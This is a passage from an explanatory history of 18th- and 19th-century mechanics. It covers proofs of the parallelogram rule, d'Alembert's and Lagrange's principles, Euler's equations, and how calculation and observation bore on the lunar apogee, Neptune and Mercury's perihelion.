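6. Halving the angle again and again gives f at 22.5°, 11.25° and so on, and the equation in step 4 then gives it at every whole multiple of these angles. All the values agree with 2cos θ. Since the angles can be as close together as one likes, a continuous f must equal 2cos θ everywhere.

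The length 2cos θ is the diagonal of a rhombus with sides of length 1, which proves the rule for equal forces. Poisson solved the equation with a power series instead of by halving angles. Step 5 also needs a reason to take the positive square root. The function 2cos 3θ also satisfies the equation in step 4 and has the same values at 0° and 90°, but it would make two equal forces 60° apart cancel. Poisson excluded this by assuming that two forces cancel only if they are equal and opposite. Lange shows that this assumption follows from the others.

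Geometry extends the result to unequal forces. Two forces at right angles form adjacent sides of a rectangle. By the rule for equal forces, each is the resultant of two forces half a diagonal long, one along the diagonal from the point where the forces act and the other parallel to the second diagonal. The two parallel to the second diagonal point in opposite directions and cancel, and the other two add up to the whole first diagonal. Forces at any other angle can each be split into a part along the diagonal of their parallelogram and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel, and the parts along the diagonal add up to the whole diagonal.

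None of these steps involves motion, mass or time, so the proof would still be valid even if Newton's second law were false. It does rely on several assumptions about forces.

| Assumption | What would happen if it were false |
|---|---|
| Two forces at a point have one resultant, which depends only on their sizes and directions | The Sun might pull Saturn less strongly while Jupiter was also pulling it |
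| All directions are alike | Two vertical forces might combine differently from two horizontal ones |
| Doubling both forces doubles the resultant | Strong forces might combine by a different rule from weak ones |
| Forces in the same direction add like numbers | Two equal pulls together might be less than twice as strong as one |
| The resultant changes continuously with the angle | The resultant might jump at some angle, as Descartes's collision rules jump when the bodies are nearly equal in size |

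Martínez Adame (2012), in *The parallelogram law in the works of d’Alembert and Kant*, finds that each of d'Alembert's proofs tacitly makes the first assumption, that any two forces can be combined into a single force. Yet d'Alembert himself showed in 1769 that two equal forces pulling in opposite directions at different points of a lever have no single equivalent force.

The fourth assumption also matters, because a consistent rule can break it and keep all the others. For example, one can draw each force as an arrow whose length is the square of the force, add the arrows in the usual way, and take the square root of the resulting arrow's length. Forces of 3 and 4 at right angles then combine to about 4.28 instead of 5, and two forces of 1 in the same direction combine to about 1.41. Someone could exclude this rule by defining two equal pulls in the same direction as twice the force of one.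 But then only experiment could show how far a force measured this way stretches a spring or how much it accelerates a cart.

### Mach's objection

Mach argued that such proofs tacitly rely on experience. He made the point most clearly about Archimedes' claim that equal weights at equal distances balance on a lever, which seems to need no evidence because there is no reason for either side to sink. Mach replied that anyone who finds this obvious already knows that the colour of the lever's arms, the position of the spectator and events nearby make no difference, and that the distances of the weights from the support do.

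D'Alembert's simplest proof of the parallelogram rule, published in 1761, is open to the same objection. He considered three equal forces pulling at 120° to one another and concluded that they balance, since there is no reason for any one to prevail. The resultant of any two must therefore be equal and opposite to the third. But this would not follow if forces also depended on, for example, their direction relative to north.

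Mach also gave a case where this kind of argument fails. A wire runs above a compass needle, parallel to it. The arrangement looks the same on the left and the right, so there seems to be no reason for the needle to turn either way. But when a current flows through the wire, the needle swings to one side. The visible symmetry isn't a symmetry of magnetism, and people would not have known this without trying it.

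A defender of the proof could define a force as something that has only a size and a direction, which would make colour and compass direction irrelevant. This definition protects the theorem but leaves open whether weights, springs and magnets exert forces in this sense. Mach's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the proof establishes a physical law without observation. The proof is still useful, because a person who has learned from ordinary life that the five assumptions hold can deduce the exact rule without measuring any resultants.

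Mathematicians also disagreed about which assumptions were basic. In 1804 Charles Duchayla published a different proof of the parallelogram rule for combining forces, which many textbooks adopted. He assumed that a force on a rigid body has the same effect at any point along its line of action. Samuel Earnshaw objected in 1845 that the rule would hold for a particle on its own even if that assumption were false. Augustus De Morgan argued in 1859 that even if statics, the study of forces in balance, explains the rule, people may be able to know it only from experience.

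### D'Alembert's three principles

D'Alembert had wider ambitions for proof. In the full title of his *Traité de dynamique* (1743), he promises to reduce the laws of equilibrium and motion to the smallest possible number ("au plus petit nombre possible") and to demonstrate them in a new way. Paty (2001), in *D'Alembert, la science newtonienne et l'héritage cartésien*, traces this demand for rational principles to d'Alembert's Cartesian education, although d'Alembert took the direction of his work from Newton. D'Alembert reduced mechanics to the principles of inertia, the composition of motions, and equilibrium.

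His proof of inertia began with a body at rest, which cannot set itself in motion because it has no reason to go one way rather than another. If a push is enough to carry the body some distance after the push ends, the body has no reason to turn left or right, or to speed up or slow down at one moment rather than another. If the cause has to keep acting instead, it acts in the same way at each moment, so the motion is again uniform.

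The argument for a straight path is better than the argument for constant speed. If every moving body lost half its speed each minute, the same thing would happen in every minute, and a body would slow down without having a particular reason to do so at any one moment. D'Alembert's argument excludes this possibility only if losing speed requires a cause and keeping it does not, which is what he had to prove.

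For the composition of motions, he considered a body that receives two pushes at once. One alone would carry it from A to B, and the other alone would carry it from A to C in the same time. He imagined the body moving across a flat board while the board slides so as to undo both motions. The pushes on the body then cancel in pairs, so it must stay where it is in space. Its path across the board must therefore be exactly the reverse of the board's movement, so the path is the diagonal of the parallelogram on AB and AC.

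D'Alembert was pleased to have avoided the axiom that two causes acting together produce the sum of their separate effects, which he considered neither simple nor evident. But his argument about the sliding board relies on much the same assumption. It assumes that the body shares the board's motion and crosses the board as it would if the board were still, as Huygens assumed in his argument about the boat.

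D'Alembert's third principle held that two bodies meeting head-on come to rest if their speeds are inversely proportional to their masses. Symmetry makes this plausible for equal bodies at equal speeds, but it does not determine what happens when the bodies are unequal. It would be just as consistent with a rule in which the speeds were inversely proportional to the square roots of the masses.

In the 1750s the Berlin Academy of Sciences asked whether the laws of mechanics are necessary or contingent truths, and d'Alembert answered in the second edition of the *Traité* in 1758. He accepted that God could have made matter obey other laws, but he took the question to be whether the laws we observe are the ones matter would follow if left to itself. He worked out by reason what matter left to itself would do, then compared this with what bodies actually do. He held that the laws were necessary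 if the two agreed, and he found that they did.

By d'Alembert's own method, reason alone could not establish which laws hold in the actual world. If the laws he deduced had disagreed with those observed, he would have concluded that the actual laws came from a special decision of the Creator, and his deductions would have described matter in some other world.

He also limited which laws he claimed were necessary. As Martínez Adame explains, he thought the laws of impact were necessary because they followed from the impenetrability of matter. But he regarded the law of fall as contingent and discoverable only by experiment, because we see only the effects of what makes bodies fall. By the same reasoning, gravitation cannot be proved.

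### Hard bodies and the origin of forces

Even for impact, different people reasoned their way to different answers. Fraser, in *D'Alembert's Principle*, describes how d'Alembert treated a hard particle that strikes a wall head-on at speed w. The particle can't go forward, so it must either stop or bounce back at some speed nw. D'Alembert saw no reason for n to have one positive value rather than another, so he concluded that n is zero and the particle stops. But Huygens had assumed that hard bodies rebound at full speed, and one could easily defend n = 1 as the only value that leaves the speed unchanged.

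D'Alembert then derived the result of a collision between two hard bodies. They must end with a common velocity v, and the velocities they lose must balance. If masses m and M arrive with velocities u and U, then m(u − v) + M(U − v) = 0, which gives v = (mu + MU)/(m + M). For example, if a body of mass 1 and speed 1 strikes a resting body of mass 2, the two move on together at speed 1/3.

D'Alembert supposed that elastic bodies have a kind of internal spring, which gives back in the opposite direction whatever velocity the body would have lost in a hard collision. In the same example, the small body loses 2/3 in the hard collision and another 2/3 from the spring, so it ends at 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The large body gains 1/3 in the hard collision and another 1/3 from the spring, so it ends at 2/3. These are Huygens's results. But real bodies give back only a fraction of the velocity, as Newton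 had found with his balls of wool and glass. D'Alembert's reasoning gives the result of a collision for any such fraction, but the fraction has to come from experiment.

D'Alembert relied on the principle of sufficient reason, but according to Stan (2025), in *Rationalist Foundations and the Science of Motion*, the German philosopher Christian Wolff used the same principle to reject hard atoms altogether. An atom has a shape, and Wolff saw no sufficient reason why it should have that shape and not another.

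In his 1750 essay *Recherches sur l'origine des forces*, Euler tried to explain where forces come from. He argued that two bodies cannot occupy the same place, so when they meet, at least one must change its motion. Inertia alone would keep both moving as before, so there must be a force, which Euler attributed to impenetrability. He took the force to be just as strong as needed to keep the bodies from overlapping. If this argument worked, forces would follow from what it is to be a body.

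Impenetrability doesn't determine the outcome, however. In the example above, it requires only that the small body not end up moving forward faster than the large one. A common velocity of 1/3 satisfies this, but so do velocities of −1/3 for the small body and 2/3 for the large one. Euler's condition that the force be as small as possible selects the common velocity, so rebound needs a further assumption about elasticity. Gravity is a harder case, since the Earth and the Moon are not in contact. Euler supposed that a subtle fluid pushes them together, but he never derived the inverse-square law from it.

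Stan adds that impenetrability meant different things in different theories of matter. If bodies consist of mass points, it means that no two points coincide. If bodies are rigid, it means that no part of one can take up space that another already occupies. If they are deformable, one body can squeeze another and take over some of its space. An argument that starts from impenetrability therefore depends on a view of what matter is like. In *Philosophical Mechanics in the Age of Reason* (2023), Katherine Brading and Stan use the term "constructive approach" for building mechanics on an account of bodies, as Euler did here, and "principle approach" for starting from general laws.

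### Rigid bodies, fluids and d'Alembert's paradox

Euler had more success with the mathematics of bodies than with the origin of forces. According to *The vis viva dispute* (Smith, 2006), it was clear by the middle of the century that Newton's laws were enough for point masses, but it was not clear whether they could cover rigid bodies or fluids. The question mattered for astronomy because the Earth wobbles on its axis, which a point mass cannot do.

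In 1750 Euler found equations for a rigid body turning about a fixed point. He later described such a body by its moments of inertia, I₁, I₂ and I₃, which measure how strongly it resists being turned about three perpendicular axes. If ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ are its rates of rotation about these axes and N₁ is the turning effect of the outside forces about the first, then

I₁ dω₁/dt = (I₂ − I₃)ω₂ω₃ + N₁,

with similar equations for the other two axes.

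These equations have consequences that are hard to guess from watching point masses. If nothing acts on a rigid body from outside, it can spin steadily about the axis with the largest or smallest moment of inertia, but a slight disturbance of a spin about the middle axis grows until the body tumbles. Anyone can check this by tossing a book, held shut with a rubber band, with a spin about each axis in turn. Euler needed no new experiment to obtain the equations, but he needed a new principle because, as Stan notes, he knew that he could not derive the laws of rigid bodies from those of mass points.

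Mathematics also resolved a dispute that had seemed to be about nature. Followers of Descartes and Leibniz had argued for decades about whether the true measure of a moving body's force is mass times velocity or mass times velocity squared. Euler called this a dispute about words and introduced both as derived quantities. If a constant force F acts on a body of mass m that starts from rest, then mv = Ft after a time t, and ½mv² = Fs after a distance s. The first quantity measures the force's effect over time and the second its effect over distance.

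In the 1750s Euler turned to fluids. He applied the second law to each small volume of fluid and supposed that neighbouring volumes only press on each other, without friction. In modern notation this gives

ρ dv/dt = −∇p + ρg,

where v is the velocity of a small piece of fluid, ρ its density, p the pressure and g the acceleration due to gravity. The term ∇p is the rate at which pressure changes from place to place, and the minus sign means that fluid accelerates toward lower pressure.

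D'Alembert had already reached a strange result by reasoning of this kind. In a work on the resistance of fluids, published in 1752, he calculated that a steady stream of ideal fluid, one without friction, exerts no force on a solid body. When such a stream flows around a sphere, the fluid is at rest at the very front, speeds up to one and a half times the speed of the stream at the widest part, and slows to rest again at the very back. If gravity is ignored, p + ½ρv² stays the same along any line of flow, where p is the pressure, ρ the density and v the speed, so the pressure is low where the fluid is fast and high where it is slow. The speeds at the back mirror those at the front, so the pressures do too, and the push from behind exactly balances the push from in front.

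A ship or a cannonball would thus meet no resistance in an ideal fluid, which has no friction. D'Alembert could find no error in his reasoning, and in 1768 he published the result as a paradox for other mathematicians to explain. Ludwig Prandtl explained it in 1904 by dropping the assumption of no friction. Even slight friction slows the fluid in a thin layer next to the body, and this layer can then separate from the surface and leave a wake of low pressure behind the body.

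Descartes's collision rules contradicted each other once one considered a moving observer, but d'Alembert's paradox involves no contradiction. His calculation is correct for the fluid it describes, and further deduction from the same assumptions could not have shown him that water is not such a fluid. He recognised the result as a problem because everyday experience, such as rowing a boat, shows that water resists motion.

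### Lagrange's general method

The *Traité* also contained a general method for bodies constrained by rods, strings or surfaces. Newton's laws are awkward for such problems because the forces exerted by the constraints are unknown. D'Alembert divided the motion that each body would have if it were free into the motion it actually has and a "lost" motion. The lost motions, if applied by themselves, must leave the system in equilibrium.

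Two equal weights on a light rod illustrate the method. Suppose the weights are fixed 1 metre and 2 metres from a pivot, and the rod starts level and at rest. Without the rod, both would accelerate downward at g. With it, the outer weight must accelerate twice as fast as the inner one, so let their accelerations be a and 2a. The lost accelerations are g − a and g − 2a. By the law of the lever, these balance if 1 × (g − a) + 2 × (g − 2a) = 0, which gives a = 0.6g. The outer weight therefore starts to fall at 1.2g, faster than in free fall. The calculation relies on the law of the lever but doesn't require the force in the rod.

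At the end of the *Traité*, d'Alembert connected equilibrium with the conservation of live force. If two forces on a machine balance, the speeds of the points where they act, measured along the forces, are inversely proportional to the forces in any small movement. A 1-kilogram weight can balance a 2-kilogram one on a lever because it would move twice as fast if the lever tipped. According to the second part of *D'Alembert's Principle* (Fraser, 1985), d'Alembert wrote that nobody he knew of had proved this principle or shown that the conservation of live force follows from it. Joseph-Louis Lagrange cited these remarks in a 1764 memoir on the Moon and later made the principle the foundation of all mechanics.

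In its general form this is the principle of virtual velocities, now called virtual work. A system is in equilibrium if, for every small movement that its connections allow, the products of each force and the distance moved along it add up to zero. Lagrange's *Méchanique analitique* (1788) combined this with d'Alembert's method. For forces F on bodies of mass m with accelerations a, and for every allowed small movement δr,

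Σ (F − ma) · δr = 0.

Lagrange used this equation to derive the equations of motion in whatever coordinates suit the problem. A pendulum of mass m and length l, at an angle θ to the vertical, can move only by changing θ. The tension in the string acts at right angles to this movement, so it drops out of the equation. The pull of gravity along the arc, −mg sin θ, therefore equals the mass times the acceleration along the arc, ml d²θ/dt². The same procedure works for hundreds of connected bodies. Lagrange boasted that his book contained no figures, and elsewhere he described mechanics as a geometry of four dimensions.

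Lagrange had less success making the first principle evident. In the first edition he introduced virtual velocities as "a kind of axiom". Later, as Pulte notes, he admitted that it was "not sufficiently evident to be established as a primordial principle". An axiom in Euclid's sense neither needs nor allows a proof, but Lagrange tried to prove this one, as did many others after him. His proof replaced the forces on a system with a single weight hanging from a cord that ran round pulleys. Since the weight descends if it can, the system is in equilibrium only if no small movement would let it descend. This makes the principle easier to believe, but it relies on how weights and pulleys behave.

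Pulte sees a shift here towards accepting a principle as an axiom because a great many known laws followed from it, whether or not anyone found it obvious. The mathematician Carl Gustav Jacobi went further in his Berlin lectures of 1847–48. According to Pulte (1998), in *Jacobi’s Criticism of Lagrange*, he rejected on both mathematical and philosophical grounds the view that mechanics could be pursued as a purely deductive science.

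### How much this mechanics owed to experiment

Clifford Truesdell, a twentieth-century mathematician and historian, complained that historians had neglected this work, leaving the Age of Reason "the Dark Ages of the history of mechanics" (quoted in Boudri, *What was mechanical about mechanics*). He argued that Euler, the Bernoullis and their contemporaries created most of classical mechanics by analysing concepts and solving mathematical problems, with little contribution from experiment.

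This is largely right about how they made their advances. Neither the equations for rigid bodies nor Lagrange's method came from measurement or experiment. Stan supports part of the thesis by describing the mechanics of this period as far from Newtonian. The *Principia*, even with all its data, did not provide a general way to treat a spinning planet, a bending rod or flowing water.

But these mathematicians did not need to repeat experiments whose results they already knew. They took the law of the lever from statics and the law of fall from Galileo. They could use the collision rules that Huygens had found and Newton had tested, and they knew from ordinary life how boats, ropes and pulleys behave. According to Pulte, Truesdell himself remarked that it was sometimes unclear in this period that "something must be assumed". In the second half of the century, most working mathematicians justified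 their principles simply by their empirical success.

In the 1770s d'Alembert, the Marquis de Condorcet and Charles Bossut turned to experiment because the theory of ideal fluids could not account for the resistance of water. They measured it by towing model boats in Paris. Even Lagrange's equation, the century's most general result in mechanics, can predict motion only once the forces are specified. It works equally well whether an attraction falls off as the square or the cube of the distance. When Lagrange and others applied it to the Moon and planets, they used the force law that Newton had obtained from astronomers' records.

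## Celestial mechanics: what calculation found and what observation decided, 1747–1915

Celestial mechanics uses the laws of motion and gravitation to calculate how planets, moons and comets move. Its most famous results depended on observation, though they can look like the product of reasoning alone. In 1846 a mathematician in Paris used records of the sky to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and wrote to the observatory in Berlin with the position. Astronomers there confirmed that the planet existed when they found it with a telescope the night his letter arrived.

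The calculations were long because every body in the solar system pulls on every other. Under an inverse-square law of attraction, the Sun and a single planet trace ellipses, but no comparably simple formula covers three bodies. Mathematicians therefore began with an ellipse, worked out the small changes (perturbations) that a third body causes, and then corrected those changes. At each stage they left out the terms they judged too small to matter.

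The records also had to be precise. Smith's *Closing the Loop* lists seven methods of calculating planetary positions that Newton knew when he began the *Principia*. All seven were accurate to about five arcminutes, a sixth of the Moon's apparent width, so their accuracy gave little reason to prefer one to another. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers using Newton's theory could predict positions to within two or three arcseconds (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute).

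### The Moon's apogee

The Moon's apogee, the point of its orbit farthest from the Earth, moves around the sky about once every nine years, as astronomers had known since antiquity. If Newton's law is right, the Sun's pull on the Moon should produce this motion, but Newton could account for only half of it.

In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut in Paris used the newer methods of calculus to work out how long the Moon's apogee takes to circle the Earth. He assumed the inverse-square law and took the lengths of the month and the year from astronomers. His calculation gave 18 years instead of the observed nine. Caparrini and Fraser (2013), in *Mechanics in the Eighteenth Century*, recount that d'Alembert and Euler also found half the observed motion.

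On 15 November 1747 Clairaut told a public meeting of the Paris Academy of Sciences that Newton's law needed an extra term. The term would shrink with distance faster than the inverse square, so it would matter between the Earth and the Moon but hardly at all between the Earth and the Sun. Bodenmann (2010), in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*, gives it as proportional to 1/r³.

Some of the replies were a priori. Whewell later wrote that people argued with great animation over whether the inverse-square law was necessary. The naturalist Buffon defended it on metaphysical grounds. Euler thought that gravity came from the motion of an ether, and that this made an exact inverse-square law unlikely from the start. Neither argument helped anyone calculate the apogee's motion. Euler's better objection was that Mercury is so close to the Sun that Clairaut's term would be too large there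 to agree with the observations.

Such a term also conflicts with Newton's comparison of the Moon with a falling stone. In each revolution of a nearly circular orbit, a 1/r³ term moves the apogee by 180 degrees times the term's share of the attraction. The missing motion was about 1.5 degrees a month, so the term would have to supply about 0.8 percent of the attraction at the Moon's distance. At the Earth's surface, 60 times closer to the Earth's center, it would be about half as strong as the ordinary attraction, and a stone would fall about 22 feet in the first second instead of 15. A term that decreased faster with distance would make the conflict worse.

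In 1748 Clairaut went back to the terms he had left out and found that they supplied the missing motion. He announced on 17 May 1749 that the inverse-square law was sufficient after all. Whewell notes that he discovered this while tracing the consequences of his own amendment. D'Alembert's later version of the theory shows what had gone wrong. Let m be the length of the month divided by the length of the year, about 0.075. The fraction of a full turn that the apogee makes in a month is then

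¾m² + (225/32)m³ + …

The first term gives about 20 degrees a year, or a circuit in 18 years. The second adds another 14 degrees a year because, although m³ is only about a thirteenth of m², its coefficient is more than nine times as large. Later terms add most of the rest. Hill, in *On the Part of the Motion of the Lunar Perigee*, blames the sixty-year delay on astronomers' inability to imagine that these higher terms could produce more than half the motion.

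Clairaut first calculated that the Moon's apogee takes 18 years to complete a circuit. The calculation contained no contradiction, and two rivals had confirmed it. He corrected his mistake by reasoning, but without the ancient records of the apogee he would have had no reason to look for it, and all three men could have gone on believing the result.

After checking Clairaut's full calculation in 1751, Euler wrote that if future calculations of Jupiter and Saturn disagreed with observation, one should doubt the calculations rather than the law. Smith argues that astronomers reasonably held a version of this attitude for the next 160 years. Newton's law does not specify which bodies exist or rule out other forces, so when a planet strays from its calculated path, the astronomer may only have left something out. On this view, astronomers had grounds to reject the law only if they searched for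 a physical cause of the discrepancy and could not find one.

### Halley's comet

Edmond Halley had noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 followed nearly the same path. He concluded that they were one comet and that it would return around the end of 1758. But the intervals between these visits were a little over 76 years and a little under 75, so repeating one or the other would put the next visit in either the autumn of 1758 or the summer of 1757.

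Clairaut worked with the astronomers Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute to calculate how long Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet. They traced the two planets' pulls on the comet through its earlier circuits as well as the current one. In November 1758 he announced that the current circuit would take 618 days longer than the last, 518 because of Jupiter and 100 because of Saturn. He predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take about a month. It reached that point on 13 March.

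The actual delay was about 585 days, so Clairaut had calculated it to within 6 percent. This was a much stronger test of gravitation than the comet's return, which anyone could have expected from the dates of its earlier visits. But he needed observations of those visits to know the orbit, and of the motions of Jupiter's and Saturn's moons to know how strongly the planets pull. He also warned that other comets, or a planet too far away to see, might disturb a body that travels so far from the Sun, and two planets beyond Saturn were in fact still undiscovered.

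### Jupiter and Saturn

By the mid-eighteenth century, astronomers comparing old and new observations could see that Jupiter was gradually speeding up and Saturn slowing down. Halley treated the changes as permanent in his tables. If the changes had continued, Jupiter would have drawn ever closer to the Sun and Saturn ever farther away. In a prize essay of 1748, Euler calculated the planets' first-order effects on each other and found them much too small to explain these changes.

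In 1785, Pierre-Simon Laplace found that the mutual attraction of Jupiter and Saturn caused the changes in their speeds. According to Caparrini and Fraser, both he and Lagrange had earlier denied this. Laplace changed his mind after deriving the ratio the changes would have if the planets were disturbing each other. The observed changes matched this ratio, which gave him a reason to do the much longer calculation of how the disturbance arose.

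The cause lies in where Jupiter overtakes Saturn. As Jupiter approaches from behind, Saturn pulls Jupiter forward and Jupiter pulls Saturn back. After Jupiter passes, the pulls reverse. If the orbits were concentric circles, the effects before and after would cancel. Because the orbits are slightly oval and have different centres, the planets are a little closer either before or after Jupiter passes, so each meeting leaves a small net change.

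These changes accumulate because the meetings keep happening in nearly the same places. Jupiter orbits the Sun in 11.862 years and Saturn in 29.457, so Jupiter overtakes Saturn every 19.86 years, in which time Saturn moves about 242.7 degrees. After three meetings Saturn has moved 728.1 degrees, or two full circuits plus 8.1 degrees, so the three meeting places shift by 8.1 degrees about every 60 years. They are about 120 degrees apart, so the pattern repeats after roughly 880 years. The small changes push each planet in one direction for about half that time, then in the other. Smith puts Saturn's greatest displacement at about a degree, twice the apparent width of the Moon.

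Laplace's result is the strongest of these cases for discovery by reasoning. He needed no new planet or force, and Ptolemy had already known the shapes of the two orbits fairly well. But nobody could have found the 880-year cycle from observations alone, because good ones covered only two centuries and other disturbances partly hid the cycle. The calculation also gave the date when the drift would peak and reverse, which astronomers could check.

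The calculation still depended on accurate measurements. Five of Jupiter's years almost equal two of Saturn's, and the length of the cycle in their motions depends on the small difference. If Saturn's period were 16 days longer, a change of less than two parts in a thousand, the cycle would take about 1,130 years. A mathematician who knew Newton's laws but not these periods could have shown that such cycles are possible, but not that Jupiter and Saturn have one.

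### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus with a telescope in 1781. Over the following decades it strayed from its calculated path, even after astronomers had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, and by the mid-1840s it was off by about 120 arcseconds. Some astronomers suggested that the inverse-square law is not exact beyond Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge independently supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus.

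Adams and Le Verrier worked backwards from the errors in Uranus's predicted position. A slower planet farther out pulls Uranus forward before Uranus overtakes it and backward afterwards. The date when the pull changed direction therefore showed when the two planets were in line, and so roughly where the unknown planet was. Uranus had overtaken Neptune in 1821, and astronomers had recorded Uranus's position well before and after that date.

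The errors constrained the planet's mass and distance much less tightly, because a heavy planet far away can have nearly the same effect as a lighter one close by. Le Verrier and Adams both guided their guesses with a numerical rule, now known as Bode's law. The distances of the known planets roughly follow this rule, but it has no basis in Newton's laws. Le Verrier put the planet at 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and Adams at about 37, but the true figure is 30. Both gave it a noticeably oval orbit, though Neptune's is almost a circle, and both estimated its mass to be at least twice the true value.

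Johann Galle in Berlin looked for the planet on 23 September 1846, the night he received Le Verrier's prediction. He found it within one degree of the predicted place, as Big Think recounts, and saw a small disc, which a star would not have shown. Le Verrier had the distance and the shape of the orbit wrong, but the two errors largely cancelled out over the relevant years. Astronomers then worked out the true orbit with the help of older observations in which Neptune had been mistaken for a star, and they calculated its mass from the motion of its moon Triton.

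Le Verrier calculated where in the sky an unknown planet should be, but the planet was still a conjecture because his argument assumed that Newton's law was exact and that only one unknown body caused the irregularities in Uranus's motion. The discovery of Neptune supported both assumptions. Smith notes that Neptune also explained small irregularities in Saturn's motion that nobody had noticed before.

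### Mercury and the planet Vulcan

Le Verrier found a similar problem at the other end of the solar system. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 he used eighteen recorded transits, in which Mercury crosses the face of the Sun, to show that the perihelion was moving about 38 arcseconds a century faster than it should. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb added six later transits and raised the figure to 43 in 1882. By his 1895 figures, this excess is a small part of the observed motion.

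| Motion of Mercury's perihelion | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Total, as seen from the Earth | 5,598.8 |
| Apparent motion caused by the slow wobble of the Earth's axis | 5,023.7 |
| Motion relative to the stars | 575.1 |
| Calculated effect of the other planets | 531.7 |
| Unexplained | 43.4 |

Astronomers could not directly observe the unexplained 43 arcseconds a century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion. They calculated the perihelion's movement from Mercury's position during transits, where its distance from the predicted position grew by only about 9 arcseconds a century. To subtract the 531.7 arcseconds a century caused by the other planets, they also needed Newton's law and those planets' masses.

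Le Verrier reasoned as he had about Uranus and proposed one or more unknown bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Later in 1859 a French doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a small dark body cross the Sun. Le Verrier accepted the report, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* describes how the case seemed so strong after Neptune's discovery that failed searches did not at first weaken it.

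Vulcan was also hard to see. Its supposed period of 20 days would put it at about a seventh of the Earth's distance from the Sun. From the Earth it would never appear more than about eight degrees from the Sun, so the best chances of seeing it were during a transit or a total eclipse. The astronomers James Watson and Lewis Swift reported unknown bodies near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm their sightings or Lescarbault's.

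### Hall's exponent

In 1894 Asaph Hall, who had discovered the moons of Mars, proposed changing the law of gravitation instead. He argued in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* that if the inverse-square law were slightly wrong, the error would probably show first in fast-moving bodies such as Mercury and the Moon. He calculated the exponent needed to fit Mercury's motion.

1. Under a force proportional to rⁿ, a planet on a nearly circular orbit turns through an angle of π/√(3 + n) radians between its closest and farthest points from the Sun. For the inverse-square law, n is −2, so the angle is π, or half a circle, and the perihelion stays where it is.
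2. Suppose instead that the force falls off as one over r to the power 2 + δ, where δ is very small. Then n = −(2 + δ), and the angle is π/√(1 − δ), which is very nearly π + πδ/2.
3. The planet turns through the same angle on its way back to the closest point. The whole trip therefore takes it through 2π + πδ, so the perihelion moves forward by πδ in each revolution.
4. Hall's value for δ was 0.00000016. This gives about 0.0000005 radians, or 0.104 arcseconds, in each revolution.
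5. Mercury goes round the Sun every 88 days, or about 415 times a century, and 415 × 0.104 is about 43 arcseconds.

The agreement is not evidence for the new exponent, because Hall chose δ to produce it. A hidden planet with a suitable mass and orbit could also produce the 43 arcseconds. A new theory of gravity could too, and Albert Einstein's general relativity did in 1915. Astronomers could not decide between these explanations by arithmetic, but they could look for the other consequences of each.

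Hall's law, for example, applies to every planet. It moves each planet's perihelion by the same angle per orbit, so the advance over a century depends only on how many orbits the planet completes. Newcomb adopted a value of δ very close to Hall's for his tables of the inner planets. The table below compares the effects of Newcomb's value with the unexplained motions known in 1895 and with later measurements, which for the first three planets come mainly from radar. The last three columns are in arcseconds per century.

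| Planet | Revolutions per century | Advance from the altered exponent | Unexplained in 1895 | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 415 | 43.4 | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.1 |
| Venus | 163 | 17.0 | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 8.65 |
| Earth | 100 | 10.5 | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 3.85 |
| Mars | 53 | 5.6 | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 1.36 |

In 1895 the altered exponent was consistent with all four planets. Venus provided little evidence because its orbit is almost circular, which makes its closest point to the Sun hard to locate. The later measurements rule out the exponent because the extra motion it would cause is about twice the unexplained motion for Venus and about four times that for Mars.

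### What ruled out the exponent and the planet

By 1903, the Moon's observed motion had ruled out Hall's exponent. The Moon orbits the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so the same δ would add about 139 arcseconds a century to the motion of its apogee. Hill had estimated in 1877 that astronomers knew this motion to about one part in 500,000, or 29 arcseconds a century. The observations were therefore good enough to test the exponent long before Hall proposed it, but astronomers lacked an equally exact calculation of the Sun's effect.

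Ernest Brown spent years on such a calculation, building on Hill's methods, and his theory of the Moon eventually had more than 1,400 terms. In 1903 he announced that the apogee's motion allowed δ to be at most about 0.00000004, a quarter of what Mercury required, so no single value of δ could fit both Mercury and the Moon. *Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein* (2022) treats both accurate prediction and accurate measurement of a theory's parameters from the phenomena as part of Newton's standard of success.

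The Vulcan hypothesis failed partly because repeated searches did not find the planet, and partly because a body heavy enough to shift Mercury's perihelion would also disturb other orbits, as Hall had mentioned. In 1895 Newcomb examined several forms of hidden matter and rejected them, many because they conflicted with the motions of Venus, the Earth and Mars. He also considered a flattened Sun, whose attraction would not follow an exact inverse-square law, but measurements showed that the Sun is too nearly round. A heavier Venus would also have helped explain Mercury's motion, but its mass would have needed to be more than a tenth greater than its effects on other planets allowed.

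Smith's conclusion that Brown's result left no workable explanation within Newton's theory is a little too strong, because a thin cloud of dust is harder to exclude than a planet. The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger was still defending a dust explanation in 1906.

Astronomers also could not have known in advance that Mercury's anomaly would require a new theory. They knew at the time that the Moon also strayed from its calculated position, by up to 15 arcseconds, and Newcomb spent decades on that problem without solving it. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones showed that Mercury, Venus and the Sun had strayed in the same pattern as the Moon, by amounts proportional to their apparent speeds. A hidden force on the Moon would not have caused this. Unlike Mercury's anomaly, these discrepancies arose because astronomers had been using the Earth's rotation as their clock, and the Earth rotates slightly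 unevenly.

Before 1915, someone might have come closer to the right correction for Mercury by reasoning about its likely form. *When effective theories predict* (2011) describes two imaginary scientists who treat Newton's theory as an approximation and devise a correction that can accommodate Mercury's motion. They might also predict the correction's rough size by assuming that the unknown numbers in it are neither very large nor very small.

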